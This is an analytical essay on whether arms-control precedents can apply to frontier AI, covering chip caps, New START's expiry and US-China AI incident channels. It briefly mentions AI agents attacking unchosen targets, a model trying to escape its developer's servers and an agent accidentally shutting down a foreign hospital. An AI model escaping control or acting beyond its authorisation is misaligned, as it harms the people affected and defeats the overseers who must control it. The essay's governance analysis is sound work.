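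Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had supervised the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons by 2023. Vaynman and Volpe point out that industry uses chemicals widely but chemical weapons play only a small part in armed forces, so inspections threaten trade secrets more than military ones. Companies lobbied to limit what inspectors could see, and the owner of a site can cover equipment unrelated to the convention. A member can also demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, though none ever has. The system didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons again after it joined in 2013.

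The chemical convention also had better timing, because governments finished negotiating it after the Cold War, when Moscow accepted inspections that it would have refused when the biological convention was signed in 1972. The biological convention is the more worrying precedent for AI, because a government could sign a ban on dangerous systems and use the lack of inspectors to violate it.

### Treaties under an embargo

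The United States signed all its Cold War arms agreements with the Soviet Union while CoCom was restricting technology sales to Moscow. In 1987, it emerged that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had broken the embargo by selling the Soviets equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. That summer, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Reagan and Gorbachev still signed the INF Treaty that December.

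Trade and arms control sometimes moved together, but not always. Richard Nixon signed a trade agreement with Moscow in 1972, a few months after SALT I, as part of a general improvement in relations. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Jimmy Carter tightened export controls and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the next treaty, SALT II. But when Moscow rejected the 1972 trade agreement in January 1975 because Congress had tied it to Jewish emigration, the SALT II talks continued. An article in War on the Rocks, which looks beyond the American and Soviet cases, also concludes that arms control is possible when relations are tense as well as when they are good.

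This record is strong evidence against the claim that export controls make agreement impossible, but weaker evidence that chip controls are harmless to an AI agreement. The Soviet Union made its own missiles. CoCom made it harder for Soviet engineers to get the computers and machine tools that would have improved those missiles, but it did not determine how many the country had. American chip controls, by contrast, help determine how many AI chips China has, and an AI agreement might well limit those same chips.

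Suppose American companies have ten million advanced chips and Chinese companies have two million, and the two governments want a cap. If they freeze both stocks, China is held to a ratio of 5 to 1, much worse than the 5 to 3 that Japan resented. If they set the cap at six million each, American companies have to shut down four million chips, while China may triple its stock. With the export controls still in place, China would have to make most of the extra chips itself, so its right to have them might be worth little for years. Congress would still see that only Americans had to give anything up.

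Washington could solve part of this by offering, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, to sell China chips up to the cap as long as inspectors found that it was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union had nothing similar to offer each other in the SALT talks, where each could only threaten to build more missiles.

### When limits work, and whether AI can meet the conditions

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue that arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they could keep one. They base these conditions on a longer history that includes medieval popes' bans on the crossbow. States want a limit if a weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but the states that have them won't give them up because they are so useful. Lamberth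 and Scharre conclude that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are "not especially valuable".

Whether states can keep a limit depends on the other four conditions in the table, which sets each beside the situation of AI.

| Condition | Example from history | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Low military value for the harm done** | States banned blinding lasers but kept nuclear weapons | Armed forces expect AI to be very valuable |
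| **A clear line** | A rule against bombing "undefended" cities proved unworkable | Nobody agrees on what counts as AI |
| **States can control their own compliance** | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and restraint collapsed | AI agents have already attacked targets that nobody chose |
| **Others can check** | Satellites could count missile silos | A state can change its software after inspectors leave |
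| **Few countries need to agree** | Two superpowers were enough for SALT I | Few can train frontier models, but many can run them |

AI does badly on most of these. Lamberth and Scharre don't expect a ban on all military AI, but they think limits on particular uses might work. They also found that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference. States mostly comply because they fear that others will respond in kind. In a study of 48 wars that Lamberth and Scharre cite, violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI could therefore be useful even though it isn't a treaty, but it would be hard to verify.

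Dodge and Hochberg object that AI is not a class of weapons that anyone can count. Lamberth and Scharre partly agree, comparing AI to electricity and a general ban on it to a 19th-century agreement not to industrialise. But 19th-century governments did restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. To limit nuclear weapons, Cold War negotiators restricted whole classes of missiles, with or without nuclear warheads, because they could see a missile more easily than what was inside it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest treating drone swarms similarly, by banning all small armed drones regardless of how capable their software is.

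A cap on chips or on very large training runs would work in the same way. Inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for a bank or an army, because the limit would apply to both. Coe and Vaynman mention that in the 1920s the great powers could have limited tanks and military lorries by banning all motor vehicles, which spies could have checked without inspections. But everyone would have had to give up cars. A limit on all AI chips would also restrict civilian use, while a limit on only the few largest training runs would not affect most businesses.

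Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They put AI in their dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges", because inspectors would need to see the inner workings of systems that will be part of almost everything an army does. This is convincing for AI in weapons but less so for compute, since their study deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They say no international agreement has limited most of the technologies they left out, but they think states had little to gain from such limits. Governments that feared losing control of a frontier model would have more to gain.

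Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict how others use AI rather than which AI systems they possess. For example, two governments could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Neither would need inspectors to notice a blackout, though they might struggle to prove who caused it. Vaynman and Volpe admit that a state can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a small cyberattack, but not for an irreversible accident.

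Lamberth and Scharre consider chips the best point of control. They want to combine this control with American dominance by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so that Washington could limit their access to large amounts of compute. In 2023 they warned that export controls might speed up the development of rival supply chains. They note that chip limits work much better before a model exists than afterwards, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Developers released freely available equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 within 14 months.

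### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years. Its inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, saying that he could not let Americans inspect nuclear sites while they were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He may have had other motives, but the reason he gave fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting a state's security. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but Russia had also stopped exchanging data, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

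Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump did not take up the offer and called for a better treaty that included China. The day after New START expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start talks soon, and it rejected an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries also restored high-level military contact, which had lapsed in 2021.

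Six months later there was still no dialogue, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 October, Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi at the coming summit in China (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026).

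The three met in Shenzhen a month later. According to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This statement does not limit any weapons by itself. Reagan and Gorbachev used the same wording in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty.

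Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that if either government seems too eager for talks, the other may demand political concessions in return. Some Russian officials, for example, would rather save nuclear talks as a bargaining chip over Ukraine.

The United States wants China included in any new nuclear arms treaty, and Russia says that Britain and France should then be covered too. A treaty among all five would have to balance ten bilateral relationships instead of one. China has so far refused to join. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each, so a freeze would leave it with less than a sixth of either arsenal. An equal limit high enough for the United States and Russia to accept would probably let China build many more warheads, which the United States wants to prevent.

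## Whether agreement is possible across rival AI blocs

A limit on frontier AI could begin with an agreement between the United States and China, whereas a nuclear treaty among five powers would have to balance ten bilateral relationships. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen summit that the United States led in AI, China came second and no other country was close. This ranking is about right for frontier models. The two countries have nevertheless spent three years joining or founding separate groups, and smaller states have had to decide which ones to join.

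### Who sits where

The AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 are the main series to have included both the United States and China. They have produced non-binding declarations and one set of promises from companies. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves. Eight months later the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among them, on its Entity List, saying, perhaps rightly, that its research helped to modernise China's military.

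Governments have made only limited commitments on AI. China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States refused. Both signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, but it was entirely voluntary. At that summit, the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The ten founders of the network of AI safety institutes were the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Their institutes test models together and compare methods, but the network has no authority over any developer. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name. China set up its own counterpart, an association of research institutions, in February 2025.

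Pax Silica deals with the supply of minerals, chips and power, and its declaration isn't legally binding. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. India joined in February 2026.

WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua reported that WAICO's members undertake to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and to make decisions through "extensive consultation". Xinhua's summary of the founding agreement mentions no power to inspect members or restrict what they build. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

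The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report on AI every year without recommending policies. The other is the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, although two of the experts are American.

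| Forum | United States | China | Russia | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summits since Bletchley** | Yes | Yes | Did not sign at Bletchley | Voluntary declarations and company promises |
| **Network of AI safety institutes** | Founder | No | No | Joint tests of models |
| **Pax Silica** | Leader | No | No | A non-binding declaration on supply chains |
| **WAICO** | No | Leader | Founder | Cooperation and advice on governance |
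| **UN panel and dialogue** | Voted against the panel | Yes | Yes | An annual report and an annual meeting |

The rival AI groups are looser than the word "bloc" suggests. A country could not belong to both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but India is in both Pax Silica and BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China and Russia. Kazakhstan helped found WAICO, and its president has accepted Trump's invitation to the G20 summit in Florida, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. Membership also brings little trust. Singapore helped found the safety network and signed Pax Silica, yet it is one of the five countries whose companies need an American licence for advanced chips.

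### Indonesia's position

Indonesia signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, joined BRICS in January 2025 and helped found WAICO in July 2026. In July 2025 it also agreed a trade framework with Washington, promising to lift restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States and to cooperate on export controls. It was not one of Pax Silica's first signatories.

Indonesia has practical reasons to deal with both China and the United States. China can offer models that anyone may download. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He has also promised to help developing countries build their own AI. But China can't easily offer chips, because Huawei does not make enough for Chinese customers. An Indonesian company that wants to run a Chinese model on a large scale will therefore probably want Nvidia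 chips.

Chinese customers are also profitable. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was to use them in a data centre near Jakarta. The sale appears to have been legal at the time. The chips' combined computing power would be more than six times the limit in the November 2026 rule.

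The November rule mostly exempts American-headquartered companies from licensing, so Microsoft, which has promised to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesia, now has an advantage over Indosat in Indosat's home market. A government that wants a national AI industry could reasonably resent this, even if it has no wish to help the Chinese army.

Indonesia could inspect its data centres more closely, as Malaysia has said it will, in the hope of getting licences quickly, or it could wait until Huawei has chips to spare. The choice matters for any later agreement because foreign governments could count the licensed chips but might have no record of Huawei's.

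A cap on computing would also need a rule for chips that one country hosts and another uses. If the 2,300 chips count against Indonesia, which hosts them, both great powers could avoid the cap by renting chips in third countries. If they count against China, someone in Jakarta has to report who the customers are. The American rule already requires suppliers to ask about this, so the records may exist before any treaty does. Indonesia might be more willing to share these records with an international body than with the Commerce Department, particularly if WAICO's other members had agreed to do the same.

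### Russia's part

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed at their three-way meeting in Shenzhen did not cover AI. Its four points are reproduced in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). The leaders promised to reform the United Nations, produce more refined petroleum and hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, and they objected to the International Criminal Court's treatment of state officials. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the goals were modest and not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

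One proposal from the summit could eventually bring Russia into talks on AI. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reported that Xi suggested regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. They could use such a mechanism to warn each other about an AI system that had gone wrong. The proposal isn't in the declaration, though, so Trump and Putin may not have accepted it.

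Whether Russia needs to be included depends on the kind of limit. Russia has not built a frontier model and has trouble buying the chips to train one, so the United States and China could cap training runs without Russia's agreement. They would still need a way to stop a company from moving a forbidden run to Russia, as the German army did with its banned pilot and tank training in the 1920s. This is a smaller problem now than it was then, because a large shipment of chips and a new power supply would be hard to hide from satellites.

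Rules on military AI are different, because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and is fighting a war with drones. In May 2024 the American official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to promise that humans would always control the use of nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. China made a statement on this with the United States that November, but Russia did not join it. A month later 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States has since moved towards Russia's position, and in November 2025 it voted with Russia against a similar resolution in a General Assembly committee.

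Russia's isolation partly explains its distance from AI talks, since the governments that organised the first summits did not want to invite a country that had just invaded its neighbour. But Russia could still vote at the United Nations, and it used its votes to oppose restrictions.

### Two texts from 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic in favour of chip controls, co-led the American side. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. Beijing said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments issued no joint text and held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

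The next contact, a meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, was shorter but produced more. Both governments reported, in nearly the same words, that the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The matching words suggest that officials negotiated the sentence in advance and that neither government could easily deny it later. The promise was also easy to make, because neither leader is likely to want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without him. It limits one use of AI but not which systems either country can build. Neither could check whether the other was complying without seeing inside its nuclear command, which no nuclear power would allow. Even if a human makes the final decision, he may have only a few minutes to accept or reject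 a machine's recommendation.

### The September channel

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The two governments described the summit differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) says that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

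Each side also has a flattering explanation for the talks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Bessent said in May he didn't think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent's explanation supports the idea that a lead makes a rival willing to negotiate, but the Chinese explanation fits the same events equally well. Both governments could also have agreed to talk because they were alarmed by what the newest models could do.

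The former American officials whom Chow interviewed valued the talks partly for what they would reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. But if Chinese officials think the Americans have come to collect intelligence, they will say less about accidents, the topic most worth discussing. This is a mild form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections.

Officials from both countries discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Bessent led the American side. Putting AI safety and tariffs in the same talks gives negotiators more to exchange, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the work on safety.

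After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said Xi had accepted Trump's term "Super Intelligence", but the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

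How firmly the two countries have committed to the channel matters more than its name, and descriptions of that commitment have varied. In September, the White House said they had agreed to establish it. In a speech about a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said they were establishing it and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After the meeting, The Straits Times described an agreement "in principle to explore" an incident-notification mechanism. It is still unclear which incidents would count or what each government would tell the other, a gap Berkowitz (2026) noted in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

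Paul Triolo told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to handle the messages. China already has some reporting rules, so the first step may be harder for the United States. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

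A government has more reason to report an AI incident the more likely its rival is to discover it anyway. Suppose reporting does the government 2 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets. If it stays silent and its rival finds out, the harm is 20, because the rival may mistake the accident for an attack. The government then does better to report when the chance of discovery is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. An agent that shuts down a foreign hospital will almost certainly be noticed, so the government has reason to report it. But if a model tries to escape from its developer's own servers, and outsiders have a 2% chance of hearing about it, the expected harm from silence is only 0.4, less than the 2 from reporting.

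These numbers are invented, but many others would show the same pattern. The channel should work best for accidents that cross a border, where a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Each government would learn much less about near-misses inside the other's laboratories, which would be better evidence of what the next accident might look like. Isolation probably makes this worse. If Chinese companies train their models at home on Chinese chips, with few foreign partners, outsiders are less likely to hear about a failure there, so Beijing has less reason to mention it.

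### What Bessent says the presidents agreed

The reported understanding on AI in military decisions comes from Bessent. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's call to keep AI under human control, which Rediff quotes from Xinhua, is in one way broader than Bessent's version, because it would also cover a civilian system that its developer could no longer control. But this was Xi's proposal, and Xinhua didn't report that Trump agreed to it.

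Even Bessent gave two versions in the same interview. In one, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Some warships can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid an AI system to do this, while the second would allow it, along with most of what armies want AI for. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough.

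Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the loose version. In September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions people must make.

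The lack of a joint text on military AI is more significant because the American and Chinese governments published a joint declaration with Russia the same day. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reported that the three countries' versions were nearly identical, differing mainly in the order in which they listed the leaders. Officials evidently had time to agree on wording, including on petroleum. Perhaps Trump and Xi only touched on military AI in conversation, or perhaps Beijing didn't want to commit itself to Bessent's formula. Either way, the understanding is a weaker commitment than the Lima sentence of 2024, which both governments put in writing.

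| Step | Did both governments publish it? | Does it limit what they can build? | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | Separate accounts, which differed | No | There was no promise to check |
| **Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024** | Yes, in nearly the same words | No, it concerns one use | No |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** | Yes, but without details | No | Only if an incident becomes visible abroad |
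| **Exchange of testing methods, November 2026** | Bessent's account | No | Partly, by trying the methods |
| **Humans in military decisions, November 2026** | Bessent's account | No, it concerns use | Hardly |

None of the five measures limits capability. Three would only improve communication, and the other two are promises about conduct that a government could break undetected. They would do little to slow the race, but they look more useful as a first step toward preventing an accidental war. The superpowers also built a hotline for that purpose before they limited any missiles.

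### Talks after the chip rule

Export controls do not seem to rule out cooperation, since Xi called for more coordination on AI risks in November 2026, three days after the chip rule came out.

Beijing does break off talks when it wants to punish Washington. It cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. It could easily have done the same in November, but chose not to. This is further evidence against Triolo's claim that American policy rules out progress on AI safety, and it suggests that Beijing doesn't consider chips as serious a grievance as Taiwan.

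The American and Chinese governments seem to be separating AI safety from chip restrictions more than they used to. The Chinese delegation used an AI safety meeting in Geneva to protest against American restrictions. China's account of the leaders' later talks in Shenzhen mentioned AI safety but not chips.

Other things might explain Beijing's patience. Xi was hosting the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, and a quarrel would have spoiled it. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times, and China has much to lose if it collapses. Foreign data centres can also keep serving their Chinese customers until 17 February, so the rule's main effect is still to come, and Beijing may react differently to losing computing power than it did to the announcement.

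The talks also require neither side to give anything up, so they can continue despite a good deal of hostility. Their survival is therefore only weak evidence that China would accept a cap on training runs while the controls remain. A critic of isolation could accept everything that happened in November and still argue that the controls have made such a cap harder to reach. Chris McGuire, who favours the controls, told the panel covered by VOA that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He attributes this limit to the competition itself. The record since 2024 does not show whether his explanation or the critics' is right.

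### Seats without limits

Trump's speech to the other APEC leaders on 19 November is evidence against the view, implied by some critics of the blocs, that limits would follow if every major power had a seat in the same forum. With Xi in the chair, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran. The United States already has a seat in most of the forums that might produce a global rule, and it uses its place in them to oppose one.

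A second case is a February 2026 conference in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible use of AI in war. Of the 85 countries that attended, only 35 signed its non-binding declaration. The United States and China attended but did not sign.

Xi's public position is much friendlier to international rules. The Daily Jagran reports that in Shanghai in July he said AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". But these are mainly demands for access, and a country that is behind gains from wider access anyway. Beijing risks little by calling for cooperation while it can count on Washington to refuse. If an American president offered a cap with inspections, China would have to show whether it would let foreigners into its data centres.

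Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (both quoted in Frudd). He seems to object less to regulation itself than to rules that other countries help write. A bilateral agreement with China would avoid that objection. It would also avoid most of the quarrels between the blocs, because it would not need the consent of the members of Pax Silica or WAICO.

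Washington's position may not last either. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November's elections, and one House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in frontier AI and a ban on superintelligence. Few of her colleagues have gone so far, and Congress can't negotiate with Beijing. But if Congress regulated American companies, a president could more easily ask China for something similar.

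An agreement between two powers would still need other countries' help later, because companies in those countries host a growing share of the world's chips, and anyone can run a model once its developer releases the weights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with matching American and Soviet drafts, which gave other countries a text to join or refuse. WAICO and the safety network might help at that stage, since each could persuade members that would not trust a rule from the other side, but neither group has a rule to offer yet.

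### Before Miami

Trump and Xi have another chance at the G20 summit, which Trump will host at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had announced Xi would attend. Putin probably won't. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026) reports that Trump said he didn't expect Putin but that Russia would send someone senior. It lists deregulation, energy security and new technologies as the summit's main subjects.

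The G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to produce a global rule on AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington had hollowed out the agenda. A private meeting between Trump and Xi matters more, because the US-China trade truce expires less than four weeks later.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that such summits should be judged by whether officials can turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements, so that presidents don't have to settle every dispute. To do that for the incident channel, the two governments would need a shared definition of an incident and an office in each capital to take calls. For the understanding on military AI, they would need one sentence that both are willing to publish.
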